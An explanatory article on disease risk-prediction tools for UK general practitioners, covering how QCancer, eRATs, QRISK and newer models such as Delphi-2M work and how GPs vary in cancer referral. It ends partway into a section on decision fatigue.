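# AI risk forecasts and clinical judgement in general practice

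## What is a disease risk forecast, and how does it reach a GP?

A disease risk forecast is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient has, or will develop, a given disease. Researchers in Britain have built many of these models for general practitioners (GPs; in the US, primary care physicians), the doctors who see patients first and decide which of them need tests or a specialist. The forecasts are meant to help doctors whose judgement may vary with experience, temperament and perhaps tiredness. It is still unclear whether they can do that without replacing the doctor's judgement.

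Suppose a man in his sixties tells his GP that he has had loose bowels for some weeks and has lost weight. Macmillan Cancer Support, a UK charity, estimates that an average GP sees seven or eight new cases of cancer a year, among hundreds or possibly thousands of patients whose symptoms could indicate it. So the GP opens QCancer, a free online calculator, enters the man's age, sex, smoking, family history and symptoms, and gets an estimate of his cancer risk as a percentage. The estimate depends heavily on the combination of these details. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* reports QCancer results for 48 invented patients who might have bowel cancer. Their risks ranged from 0.18% to 18.04%, and among the half with risks above 3%, the median was 4.65%.

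If the man's figure is 4.65%, then of 1,000 people with the same entries, 46 or 47 would have undiagnosed bowel cancer and more than 950 would not. The calculation does not show which group he belongs to.

### Disease now and disease later

QCancer estimates the chance that the man has a cancer today. Electronic risk assessment tools, or eRATs, also estimate the chance of a current cancer. They grew out of research by Willie Hamilton, now at the University of Exeter, on the symptoms that patients bring to GPs. QRISK instead estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and GPs use it in deciding whom to offer a statin. Delphi-2M, a research model from 2025, estimates the risk of more than a thousand diseases up to twenty years ahead.

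If a patient has a high chance of having cancer now, the GP has reason to arrange a test or referral this week. A high chance of developing heart disease within ten years is a reason to talk about tablets and smoking, and nobody will know for a long time whether the forecast was right. The boundary between present and future disease is partly a convention. In *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*, Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2025) counted a cancer as already present if it was diagnosed within two years, reasoning that an existing cancer would probably become apparent in that time. A fast-growing tumour that began after the consultation would also count if it was diagnosed within those two years.

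Their models, which they offer as an improvement on QCancer, show how a forecast of present disease comes about. GPs in England record diagnoses, symptoms and test results as standard codes. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland took the coded records of 7.46 million adults, 129,715 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within the two years, and fitted a multinomial logistic regression, a standard statistical method for outcomes that fall into several categories. The regression yields a weight for every predictor (age, deprivation, family history, rectal bleeding and so on) and every type of cancer. For a new patient the program adds up the weights that apply, plus a constant, to get a score *s* for each type, and converts the scores into probabilities:

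probability of cancer type *k* = exp(*s*ₖ) / (1 + exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

Here *n* is the number of cancer types, and the 1 stands for having no cancer. Adding the probabilities for all types gives the chance of having any cancer. The model has separate equations for men and women. One version uses history and symptoms alone, and another adds routine blood tests.

An eRAT needs less arithmetic, because its figures come directly from studies of single symptoms, pairs of symptoms and repeat visits. Hamilton, Mounce and colleagues (2023) give lung cancer as an example in *Protocol for a pragmatic cluster randomised controlled trial assessing the clinical effectiveness*. A person of 40 or over who coughs up blood has a 2.4% chance of having lung cancer. The chance is 9.2% if the person has also lost weight, and 17% if they come back a second time still coughing up blood.

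### Reading the number

Discrimination is how well a model separates patients with the disease from those without it. Researchers usually express it as the area under the curve (AUC), also known as the c statistic. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Calibration is how closely the stated risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about three in every 100 patients given a 3% risk will have the disease. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every risk from a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged but make the stated risks far too low.

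Hippisley-Cox and Coupland tested their models on another 2.64 million patients in England. With blood tests, the AUC for any cancer was 0.876 in men and 0.844 in women; without them, it was only 0.002 lower. The models performed worst on cervical cancer, with an AUC of 0.694. Some of the overall performance reflects the patients' wide age range, from 18 to 84. Cancer becomes much more common with age, so age alone would put many pairs of patients in the right order. Predicted risks closely matched observed risks in England, but were too high in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The researchers think this was probably because the records from those countries had no linked hospital or registry data and so missed some cancers. The existing QCancer models gave risks that were too low for most cancers.

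To judge how much weight to give a warning, a GP needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a tool has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people with the disease) and 90% specificity (it does not flag 90% of people without it). The tool flags 9 of the 10 patients with cancer. It also flags a tenth of the other 990, which makes 99 false alarms. Of the 108 people flagged, 9 have cancer, or about 8%. One of the 892 unflagged patients also has cancer. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had cancer, the same tool would flag 90 people with cancer and 90 without, and the positive predictive value would be 50%. Most false alarms in general practice occur because the disease is rare, and a somewhat better model will not eliminate them.

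Someone also has to choose the threshold, the level of risk at which to act. For urgent cancer referrals in England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, set it at 3% in its guideline *Suspected cancer* (2015). Few recommendations in the previous guideline corresponded to a predictive value below 5%. NICE explains that its guideline group wanted a lower figure to improve diagnosis, and settled on 3% after weighing the financial cost and clinical drawbacks of investigating more people. At 3%, doctors investigate about 32 people without cancer for each one who has it. The group went below 3% for children and young people, and did not apply the threshold to tests that GPs can readily order themselves, such as chest X-rays.

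The eRATs prompt the GP when a patient's estimated cancer risk reaches 2%. Macmillan, which helped to develop them, wanted to catch patients at "low risk but not no risk", who can fall outside the guideline. It judged that a lower threshold would cause "prompt fatigue".

Small changes around the threshold move large numbers of people across it. In Hippisley-Cox and Coupland's English test, QCancer identified 78.1% of cancers in men and 66.0% in women at the 3% threshold, while their new model without blood tests identified 82.6% and 77.4%. By subtraction, the new model identified 3,553 more cancers. It also put about 134,500 more people above the threshold, or roughly 38 for each extra cancer.

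Applying NICE's 3% to a calculator's output is also complicated because the two take different patient characteristics into account. NICE worked out its figure for symptoms and let very few personal characteristics alter its advice: age, smoking for lung cancer, and asbestos exposure for mesothelioma. QCancer also uses family history, deprivation and existing illnesses. Two patients with identical symptoms may therefore come under the same NICE recommendation but get different percentages from QCancer.

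The 3% rule no longer determines whether a GP refers the man with loose bowels. Since 2023 NICE has advised GPs to offer patients like him a faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which measures blood in a stool sample, and to refer those with at least 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram. *COLOFIT*, a study of patients with bowel symptoms in Nottingham, estimates that someone exactly at that cut-off has a 0.6% risk of cancer. This figure is only roughly comparable with the 3%, which is an average over everyone with a given symptom. Still, a cheap test has changed the level of risk at which it makes sense to act. *COLOFIT* also estimates that using a model that combines the stool result with age, sex and two blood measurements would reduce investigations by about 20% while missing a similar number of cancers.

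### Models of whole medical histories

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M. Unlike a regression on symptoms, it uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Just as a chatbot estimates the next word fragment from the ones before it, Delphi-2M estimates a patient's next medical event, and when it will happen, from their earlier events and their age at each one. The possible events are 1,256 diagnoses and death. The researchers also added blank "no event" entries throughout the records, about one every five years, so that the estimates would account for ageing during long healthy periods. The model also uses sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking as background information.

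The model is a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It uses a person's age where GPT-2 uses a word's position in the text, and it has a second output that predicts the time until the next event. Given any partial medical history, it produces a daily rate for every disease. A program can then simulate that person's future by drawing an event at random according to those rates, adding it to the history, and repeating.

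Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a volunteer research cohort of about half a million people. On 100,639 other participants, its average AUC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years away. The researchers then ran the model, without adjusting it, on registry data covering 1.93 million Danes, and the average was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar UK test with a year's gap between forecast and outcome. These averages are lower than the cancer models' 0.84 to 0.88, but the researchers calculated them by comparing people of the same sex and similar age, which excludes any accuracy gained simply from predicting that older people fall ill more often.

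An AUC of 0.7 means that if one patient develops a disease and another doesn't, there is a 70% chance that the model ranked the first as higher risk. It doesn't measure how often a particular prediction comes true. This is easy to misread, and an article by three business-school academics, republished by Warwick Business School, describes an AUC of 0.7 as about 70% accuracy. In the simulated futures, 17% of diagnoses were correct in the first year and fewer than 14% after twenty years, compared with 12 to 13% using age and sex alone.

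Delphi-2M matched the single-disease scores that doctors already use for cardiovascular disease and dementia. For diabetes, it did worse than one blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar.

Delphi-2M's limits come largely from its data. Biobank volunteers are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population. Most joined between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data leave out people who died before they could join, and there is too little follow-up past 80 for reliable forecasts. Only some participants have hospital data, and the model reproduces these gaps as if they were real differences in health. For example, it predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate in people with any other hospital record. Shmatko and colleagues also warn against reading its associations as causes that a doctor could act on. Because its inputs are past diagnoses, it offers little help with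 a complaint that a patient is reporting for the first time.

Aladynoulli, which Sarah Urbut and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, is a Bayesian model that updates a patient's estimated risk with each new diagnosis. Urbut explains in Mass General Brigham's *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes* that the model condenses histories covering 348 diseases into 21 "signatures", patterns of illness that tend to develop together. A patient's risk of any one disease is a weighted mixture of the risks associated with each signature, and the calculation also includes inherited genetic risk. The team used more than 683,000 records from UK Biobank and two American collections. For breast cancer within a year, the AUC was 0.782, against 0.549 for the older Gail model, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics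 to Predict Risk* (2026). The Gail model's score is barely better than guessing, so the comparison with QRISK3, the current version of QRISK, is more telling for GPs. Aladynoulli's developers report in Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Clinical Risk-Assessment Model Predicts Future Diseases Based on Existing Patient Data* that it beat QRISK3 on ten-year cardiovascular risk.

Neither Aladynoulli nor Delphi-2M is in clinical use. Aladynoulli's developers are still looking for ways to bring it into practice, and the academics writing for Warwick think it is too early for patients or doctors to use Delphi-2M. The tools GPs can use now are QCancer, the eRATs and QRISK, though few GPs use the cancer tools.

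### Three routes to the GP

*Availability and use of cancer decision-support tools*, a survey of UK practices, records that all 10,000 or so practices in England received Hamilton's cancer risk tables in 2012, printed on mouse mats and flipcharts. A year later, the tables were added to Vision, a brand of GP record software, and QCancer was added to another brand, EMIS Web.

The simplest route is a calculator that the GP opens when needed, but the GP has to suspect something first and then find the time to use it. Even if the calculator is built into the record system, someone may have to activate it manually, as with QCancer in some EMIS practices. If the record system has no calculator, the GP copies figures into an outside one. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, has published the complaint that this adds work and makes errors more likely in numbers such as blood pressure. NHS England told the magazine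 that it was working with suppliers to get QRISK3 into GP systems, but gave no date.

A pop-up can alert GPs who had not suspected cancer. Every day, the eRAT software checks the records of patients aged 40 and over, using coded symptoms and blood tests from the past year. If a patient's risk of any cancer it covers is 2% or more, a box showing the figure appears when the GP opens the record. This helps most when a patient has seen several doctors and none of them has connected the symptoms. In the version that Macmillan describes, the record system usually updates overnight, so a symptom entered in the notes during an appointment doesn't trigger a new prompt until afterwards. To see how the symptom changes the risk during the appointment, the GP has to enter it in a separate checker.

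The third route takes place outside the consultation. Software ranks a practice's patients by risk, and a practice manager or data analyst works from the list. Optimise, a research tool from the University of Leeds, would find people at high risk of heart, kidney and metabolic disease in this way. Pulse reported that, in a test on 416,000 records, the roughly one in ten patients it ranked highest accounted for 74% of cardiovascular deaths over ten years. The ranking is impressive, but the reported figures also imply that about four in five of the people flagged did not die of cardiovascular disease in that time.

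Most forecasting tools never reach any of these routes. To find out why, Juliet Usher-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed policy reports and research and brought together 22 experts, including GPs, software developers and regulators. *Bringing modern risk-prediction tools into primary care*, a summary from THIS Institute in Cambridge, which was involved in the work, attributes the problem mainly to factors outside the models. Other NHS bodies buy the IT for GP surgeries, which often have disjointed software and basic computers, and short appointments often leave no time for anything new. In a companion paper, Taylor, Peek and colleagues (2026) identified 15 barriers from 12 earlier reviews, including poor links between the tools and patients' records. Their *Enabling digital multifactorial risk assessment in primary care* lists 14 features that a usable tool should have, such as a design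 developed with clinicians and the public.

Usher-Smith's group compared five technical ways of connecting a tool to GP systems, from custom-built software for each tool to a shared set of standard, reusable ones. PHG Foundation's *Risk prediction tools in primary care* (2026), from a health policy organisation that took part, sorts the resulting fifteen recommendations under four conditions:

- developers of tools and of record systems work together, and with clinicians, from the start
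- the NHS provides shared infrastructure, for instance a library of tools that plug into any record system through standard interfaces
- regulators make clear what evidence they want on how a tool performs once it is in use
- liability does not fall on the manufacturer alone, and developers know when and how they will get paid

The group thinks one or two of these alone would probably not bring the tools into routine care. That seems right for the library at least, since a supplier has little reason to integrate a tool if nobody has settled who is responsible for its mistakes.

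### What "support" means

Developers and guideline writers consistently describe the forecasts as help for a doctor who remains in charge. Macmillan calls its tool "an aid to clinical decision-making" and adds that GPs "are not compelled to act" on the scores, which do not go into the patient's record. Hamilton and colleagues' protocol allows a GP who sees a prompt to review the patient, order tests or refer, and leaves the choice to the clinician and patient. NICE says its guideline is not mandatory and does not override a professional's responsibility to decide what suits the individual. Cancer Research UK tells GPs to follow national guidelines and also use "your own clinical judgment or gut feeling".

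For example, if the man's stool test result is under 10 micrograms but the GP still has strong concerns because his symptoms persist without explanation, NICE advises against letting the result delay the referral.

Shmatko and colleagues also describe models like theirs as "useful additions" to current diagnostic methods "rather than replacements", but their reason is the biases in the data. Better data could weaken that argument, but NICE's would hold even for an excellent model because it is based on who is responsible for the patient.

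The forecast also depends on what the doctor asks and records. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland note that patients do not mention every symptom and that GPs do not record every one they hear about. When building their models, they treated any symptom missing from the record as absent, so the man's risk will come out lower if nobody asks about his weight.

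## How much do doctors differ, and does experience make them better?

Two GPs may both ask the man with loose bowels about his weight and record the same answer, yet one refers him and the other asks him to come back in a month. A risk model gives the same figure whenever it gets the same entries, which is a large part of its appeal. How useful this consistency is depends on how much doctors vary and whether their variation is a fault.

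### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, a book about professional judgement, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Bias is an average error in one direction. Suppose the man's true risk is 4.65%. If every GP in a town put it at 10%, the town would have a bias but no noise. If half of them said 1% and the other half 8.3%, their average would be right, but there would be a lot of noise.

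*How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business article about the book, describes Kahneman and his co-authors' types of noise. Level noise is variation in people's average responses. For example, a strict GP refers fewer patients than a lenient one, whatever the complaint. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. Two GPs might refer equally often but choose different patients, because one worries about weight loss and the other about tiredness. Occasion noise is variation within one person. The article's example is a radiologist, who may read the same mammogram differently on different days. A doctor's judgement may also change over the working day.

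Interviews with GPs seem to show pattern noise. According to *Understanding GPs' referral decisions for younger patients with symptoms of cancer*, some GPs apply the age limits in cancer guidelines more rigidly than others. GPs who have come across cancer in a younger person, at work or in their own lives, are also more likely to consider an urgent referral for a young patient. So a 35-year-old's chance of referral may depend partly on which GP they see.

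### Why the same risk can lead to different decisions

Two GPs can agree that a patient has a 2.5% risk of cancer but disagree about whether to refer. If one refers patients at a risk of 1% or more and the other at 5% or more, only the first will refer this patient. Because they agree on the risk, a better forecast would not resolve their disagreement about when to refer.

Burton, McLernon and Lee (2017), in *Distinguishing variation in referral accuracy from referral threshold*, define the threshold as the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between referring and not referring. A threshold therefore implies a judgement about how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary referral. Of 100 patients with a 1% risk, one has cancer and 99 do not, so a GP who is indifferent about referring them treats one missed cancer as equivalent to 99 unnecessary referrals.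 A GP whose threshold is 5% treats it as equivalent to 19.

Differences in the risk threshold for referral would change how many patients hospitals see. *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* estimates how many adults aged 40 or over see a GP in England each year with symptoms or test results that reach a given risk of one of the 11 most common cancers. The estimate is 5,682 per 100,000 at a 3% threshold and only slightly higher, 6,156, at 2%, but it rises to 12,932 at 1%.

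Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people sort ambiguous cases, gives researchers a way to measure a doctor's threshold separately from the doctor's ability to tell patients apart. The theory treats each patient as giving the GP a weaker or stronger impression that a referral is needed. Patients who should be referred give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The GP refers everyone whose impression exceeds some cut-off, called the criterion. Researchers estimate both quantities from the GP's hit rate *H* (the share of patients needing referral whom the GP refers) and false alarm rate *F* (the share of the others whom the GP also refers):

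discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the GP is guessing. A *c* of 0 means the GP leans neither way, a positive *c* means the GP needs a lot of evidence before referring, and a negative *c* means the GP needs little.

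Two GPs could both have a *d′* of 0.79, but one could have a *c* of −0.79 and the other a *c* of 0.21. The formulas imply that the first would refer 88% of the patients who need it and 65% of those who don't, while the second would refer 57% and 27% respectively. The first GP would miss far fewer patients who need referral and send far more people for unnecessary tests, but would be no better at telling the two groups apart.

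### Testing the same GPs on two cancers

Those figures are realistic because they come from a study of English GPs, the second of two by a group at Imperial College London. The *d′* is the study's average, and the criteria are one standard deviation above and below its average criterion.

The first, *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* (Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues, 2018), gave 216 GPs 44 vignettes, short written descriptions of hypothetical patients who might have lung cancer. Each patient had one or two symptoms, such as a cough, breathlessness or weight loss. The researchers left out coughing up blood because they expected GPs to refer any patient with that symptom immediately. They calculated each patient's risk by multiplying the odds of lung cancer for someone of that age and smoking history by a figure for each symptom. GPs could also ask for a chest X-ray, which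 was normal for all but two patients. A normal X-ray multiplies the odds by 0.45, so the researchers counted a patient as needing urgent referral if the risk before the X-ray was above 6.43%, which a normal result lowers to NICE's 3% threshold.

About a year later, the group ran a similar study with the 48 invented bowel cancer patients mentioned earlier. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* gives the results for 252 GPs, of whom 165 had also taken part in the lung study.

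| | Lung cancer | Bowel cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent referrals among patients above the threshold | 46% | 74% |
| Urgent referrals among patients below the threshold | 23% | 46% |
| Average discrimination, *d′* (range) | 0.77 (−0.28 to 1.91) | 0.79 (0.10 to 1.92) |
| Average criterion, *c* (range) | 0.50 (−1.44 to 2.02) | −0.29 (−1.80 to 1.41) |

Among the 165 GPs who assessed both cancers, those who readily referred patients with possible lung cancer tended to do the same for bowel cancer (correlation between criteria, *r* = 0.39). Their discrimination for one cancer was uncorrelated with their discrimination for the other (*r* = 0.01).

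The researchers call the inclination to refer "relatively stable", which is fair, but the stability is limited. A correlation of 0.39 means that a GP's criterion for one cancer accounts for about 15% of the variation in the criterion for the other. GPs were also reluctant to refer for lung cancer and quick to refer for bowel cancer, and the gap between the average criteria for the two cancers is larger than the standard deviation among GPs in either study. The researchers suggest that GPs may see more benefit in finding bowel cancer because it is more treatable, but they did not test this.

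The researchers interpret the lack of correlation in discrimination as a sign that GPs' knowledge of symptoms is specific to each cancer. A GP might know which symptoms suggest lung cancer but be less sure which suggest bowel cancer. That is plausible, but the measurements were also imprecise. Each *d′* was estimated from only 22 or 24 patients on either side of the threshold, so chance alone could produce much of the observed spread between GPs. Chance accounts for a much smaller part of the spread in the criterion. The studies are therefore good evidence that GPs differ in how readily they refer, but weaker evidence about whether some are consistently better judges of risk.

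Average discrimination was modest, which the researchers attributed to the weakness of symptoms as evidence. Rectal bleeding, for example, has a positive predictive value of only 2.9% for bowel cancer. But weak symptoms cannot fully explain the result, because the correct answer in each vignette depended on the patient's calculated risk, not on whether the patient turned out to have cancer. A GP who knew how much weight to give each feature could have got every case right, so the GPs evidently did not know the weights well enough. The task was still hard, as the median risk was 4.65% for the bowel patients above the threshold and 1.30% for those below it.

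Most GPs shared some of the same mistakes. Three of the lung patients they most often failed to refer had breathlessness, and GPs missed them about four times in five. In three-quarters of these misses, the GP's working diagnosis was a chronic lung condition such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Only 11% mentioned possible cancer. By contrast, weight loss led GPs to refer many patients whose risk was below the referral threshold. A mistake that most GPs make is a bias, and a second GP would often repeat it.

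The reasons some GPs refer more readily than others are less clear. Women were more inclined to refer than men in both studies, though the difference was only just statistically significant in the first. In the bowel study, GPs who reported more stress from uncertainty also referred more. Women reported more of this stress, but it explained only about a tenth of the difference between the sexes. Values also matter. *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPs who saw more benefit to patients in referral were more likely to refer.

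### Variation between practices and missed cancers

Every GP sees the same patients in a vignette study, so their decisions are easier to compare than real referrals. But real referrals show whether the differences appear outside an online test.

Burton and colleagues used national data from 2010 to 2014 on 5,479 English practices, covering more than a million new cancers. They calculated each practice's sensitivity, meaning the share of its patients with cancer who had been diagnosed through an urgent "two-week wait" referral. The average was 47.4%. They also needed the number of patients who had possible cancer symptoms but neither cancer nor a referral. Nobody records this number, so they estimated it by assuming that 3% of patients with such symptoms have cancer.

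On these figures, 36.8% of practices referred significantly more or less readily than average, while 22% were significantly better or worse at choosing whom to refer. This fits the vignette studies, in which GPs differed most clearly in how readily they referred.

Burton and colleagues then modelled what would happen if all practices referred like the fifth of practices with the highest referral rates. Urgent referrals would rise by 36.9%, but the number of cancers found through them would rise by only 3.3%. Many cancers that urgent referrals do not find are diagnosed after a routine referral or an emergency admission, some later than they should have been.

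*Concordance with urgent referral guidelines in patients presenting with any of six* (Wiering, Lyratzopoulos and colleagues, 2021) followed 48,715 patients who saw a GP in 2014 or 2015 with one of six warning signs, such as a breast lump, rectal bleeding or difficulty swallowing. The guidelines recommended urgent referral for all of them, but GPs referred 40% within two weeks. The rate ranged from 17% for patients with difficulty swallowing to 68% for those with a breast lump.

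Of the 29,045 patients whom GPs did not refer urgently, 1,047 (3.6%) were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Among those with iron-deficiency anaemia, the proportion was 9.5%. As a group, then, the patients not referred urgently had a risk above NICE's 3% threshold. The comparison is slightly unfair to the GPs, because Wiering and colleagues counted any cancer, including ones unrelated to the warning sign. The figures also cannot show how many of these patients would have done better with an urgent referral.

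The same study estimated variation between clinicians separately from variation between practices. The odds of referral differed by a factor of 2.62 between the top and bottom of the middle 95% of clinicians, after allowing for the patients' age, sex, deprivation, other illnesses and type of symptom. For practices the factor was 1.62. If a typical clinician would refer a given patient 40% of the time, a clinician at the bottom of the clinicians' range would refer the patient about 29% of the time, and one at the top about 52%. Which doctor a patient sees within a practice therefore seems to matter more than which practice they attend.

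*Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* cites English research linking practices' higher rates of urgent referral to lower mortality from common cancers and fewer late diagnoses. This is hard to reconcile with the small gain in Burton's model. Earlier referral may have benefits that are missed by counting only the cancers found through urgent referral. Practices that refer a lot may also differ in other ways, and earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival even when it does not postpone death.

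Public statistics can obscure these differences. English practices can see what proportion of their urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, and earlier researchers had suggested that a high proportion, combined with high sensitivity, was a sign of good practice. In both vignette studies, GPs from practices with a high proportion were less inclined to refer and no better at discriminating. A practice can raise this proportion by referring only the most obvious cases.

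### Which variation is unwanted?

Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that the word "unwanted" is very important to the definition of noise. He gave the example of two doctors who give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. Differences in referral are harder to judge, because the right decision depends partly on what the patient wants. Two 85-year-old patients with the same anaemia may have the same risk of bowel cancer, but one wants to know if they have it, while the other has heart failure and does not want a colonoscopy. A GP who refers only the first is responding to a relevant difference between them.

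Wiering and colleagues found that patients with four or more other illnesses were a little less likely to get an urgent referral than patients with none (odds ratio 0.87). Some patients may have declined a referral. In other cases, the GP may have had a good alternative explanation for the symptoms, or may have blamed an existing illness too quickly. Coded records do not distinguish these cases.

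Local services account for another part of the variation. *Contribution of primary care organisation and specialist care provider to variation* (Burton, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) covers 6,379 English practices and the local NHS bodies that commissioned their services. Differences between these bodies' areas accounted for 21% of the variation between practices in urgent referral rates, and for 42% of the variation in the share of cancers found through urgent referral. Where one hospital trust served several areas, the trust accounted for about two-thirds of the local effect. The data do not show how this happens. Hospitals might discourage referrals or lack capacity for tests, or GPs and specialists in an area might share habits.

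One possible mechanism, proposed in *The effect of local hospital waiting times on GP referrals*, is that GPs always refer patients they suspect of having cancer, but take waiting times into account when they think cancer is unlikely. A pilot scheme that shortened waits offers modest support. In *How do family doctors respond to reduced waiting times for cancer diagnosis*, bowel cancer referrals rose by 54% in practices covered by the scheme and by 43% in the comparison practices. These are raw figures, and most of the increase would evidently have happened anyway.

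A GP who sends fewer low-risk patients to an overloaded hospital may be acting sensibly. But patients with the same symptoms and wishes then have different chances of getting a test depending on where they live. For patients, this is still unwanted variation, although the GP did not cause it and cannot easily correct it.

Chance also affects a practice's figures. A small practice may have few cancers in a year, and some cancers produce more obvious symptoms than others, so its figures will vary even if its doctors stay the same. Both of Burton's studies therefore left out practices with fewer than 50 cancers over five years. But practices still differ after adjustment for the kinds of patients they have, and differences are found in other countries too. *GP referrals for suspected cancer in Ireland* describes such variation in Denmark.

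The vignette studies are still the clearest evidence of noise, because GPs' responses varied widely even though the simulated patients had no wishes or local hospital to explain the differences. However, some GPs may have been applying a threshold suited to the services they knew. Each GP also saw each patient only once, so the studies cannot show how often the same GP would have made a different decision on another day.

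### Years in practice

Most of the evidence gives little reason to think that experience makes doctors more accurate, and so more likely to agree with each other, though not much of it concerns GPs estimating risk.

*The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations that compared doctors' knowledge or quality of care with their age or years since qualifying. Performance fell with experience on every measure in 32 of them and on some measures in another 13. Thirteen found no association. Only two found improvement that did not later reverse, one of them on only some measures. Many of the evaluations measured knowledge or adherence to current standards, which favours doctors who trained recently, so an older doctor may score badly without having become worse at judging individual patients.

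*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) analysed 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 or over, treated by 18,854 hospital doctors. It compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients. Within 30 days, 10.8% of patients died if their doctor was under 40, and 12.1% if the doctor was 60 or over. But among doctors who treated large numbers of patients, death rates were not associated with the doctor's age. Treating many patients may maintain a doctor's skills, or the doctors who stay busy late in their careers may have been better to begin with. The result does not necessarily apply to GPs, because it comes from hospital care, where treatment matters as much as diagnosis.

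The results are slightly more favourable in mental health. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of how accurately 4,607 clinicians made judgements such as diagnoses and prognoses. More experienced clinicians were more accurate, but only by 0.12 of a standard deviation, so the average experienced clinician does better than about 55% of the less experienced ones.

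The two vignette studies of GPs and cancer differed on whether experience matters. In the lung study, GPs with 18 or more years in practice had the lowest average discrimination, 0.66, against 0.83 for those with six years or less. The most experienced GPs correctly referred 8.5 of the 22 patients above the threshold, while the newest referred 11. Kostopoulou and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions, because they had not recruited a representative sample at each level of experience. They deliberately invited more highly experienced GPs to the bowel study, where experience ranged from one to 42 years. In that study, experience was not significantly associated with discrimination or inclination to refer.

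This evidence doesn't show how a particular doctor changes over a career. A GP with 30 years' experience also trained 30 years ago, so studies that compare doctors at one moment cannot easily separate the effect of practice from the effect of old training. Experience may help with things vignettes leave out, such as getting a reluctant patient to mention a symptom or noticing that a computer's advice is wrong. But there is no good evidence that experience makes GPs better at estimating the risk of cancer from a given set of symptoms.

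### Why practice may not teach risk

To learn what a 3% risk looks like, a GP would need to make many estimates and find out what happened each time. GPs rarely get the chance to do this.

A GP sees only seven or eight new cancers a year, spread over many types, so it is hard to learn from experience how much risk a set of symptoms carries. Suppose a GP sees 20 patients in a year with symptoms that carry a 3% risk of cancer. There is a 54% chance that none of them has it, compared with 82% if the risk were 1%. A GP who sees no cancer among these patients therefore learns very little about which figure is right, and would need to see hundreds of similar patients to tell the two apart with any confidence.

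The feedback GPs get depends on their own decisions. They make about 65 urgent cancer referrals a year on average, according to *How GPs communicate the urgent suspected cancer referral pathway to patients*, and hospitals are supposed to confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days, so a GP should learn fairly soon about the patients referred. There is no such system for patients who aren't referred. Those who get better may not come back, while a cancer may take months to emerge and may be found by another doctor. A GP who puts breathlessness down to chronic lung disease and doesn't refer the patient will seldom find out quickly if that was wrong. The occasional missed cancer that does come to light may then influence the GP more than one case should, as the interviews about younger patients suggest.

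Experience should help more when doctors quickly learn how most of their cases turned out. A GP who prescribes an antibiotic for a bladder infection will usually hear within days if it hasn't worked, and will treat many more bladder infections than cancers.

Researchers can create similar conditions artificially. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) asked 157 GPs, seven of them trainees, to estimate the bowel cancer risk of 20 hypothetical patients. After each estimate, the GPs saw QCancer's figure for the same patient. Their initial estimates moved closer to QCancer's as they worked through the cases. Ordinary practice could not have given them feedback on 20 possible cancers in two short sessions. But the feedback was a calculator's estimate, not a patient's diagnosis, so the GPs were also learning QCancer's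 errors. The study did not check whether the improvement lasted when they returned to their surgeries.

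## Does fatigue change doctors' decisions?

The vignette studies do not show whether a GP who refers the man with loose bowels at nine in the morning would also refer him at half past five. If tiredness changes the decision, it is a source of occasion noise, which a consistent forecast might help to correct. The suspected cause is usually called decision fatigue, a proposed decline in the quality of people's decisions after they have made many in a row.

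Time spent making decisions, time of day and lost sleep often go together, but they are distinct. A GP who starts work at two in the afternoon has made few decisions by three, even though it is late in the day. A doctor who was on call all night may be short of sleep before the first patient arrives. Decision fatigue refers only to the effect of making many decisions in a row, but most researchers measure it by the time of day or the patient's place in the day's list, because appointment systems record those.

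### Why deciding might become harder

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of research on "ego depletion". The psychologist Roy Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited mental resource, and that every act of will uses some of it up. If making a choice is an act of will, a morning of choices should leave less for the afternoon. Psychologists have since tested ego depletion across many laboratories, using plans they registered beforehand. According to Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, these experiments show that any effect is probably close to zero.

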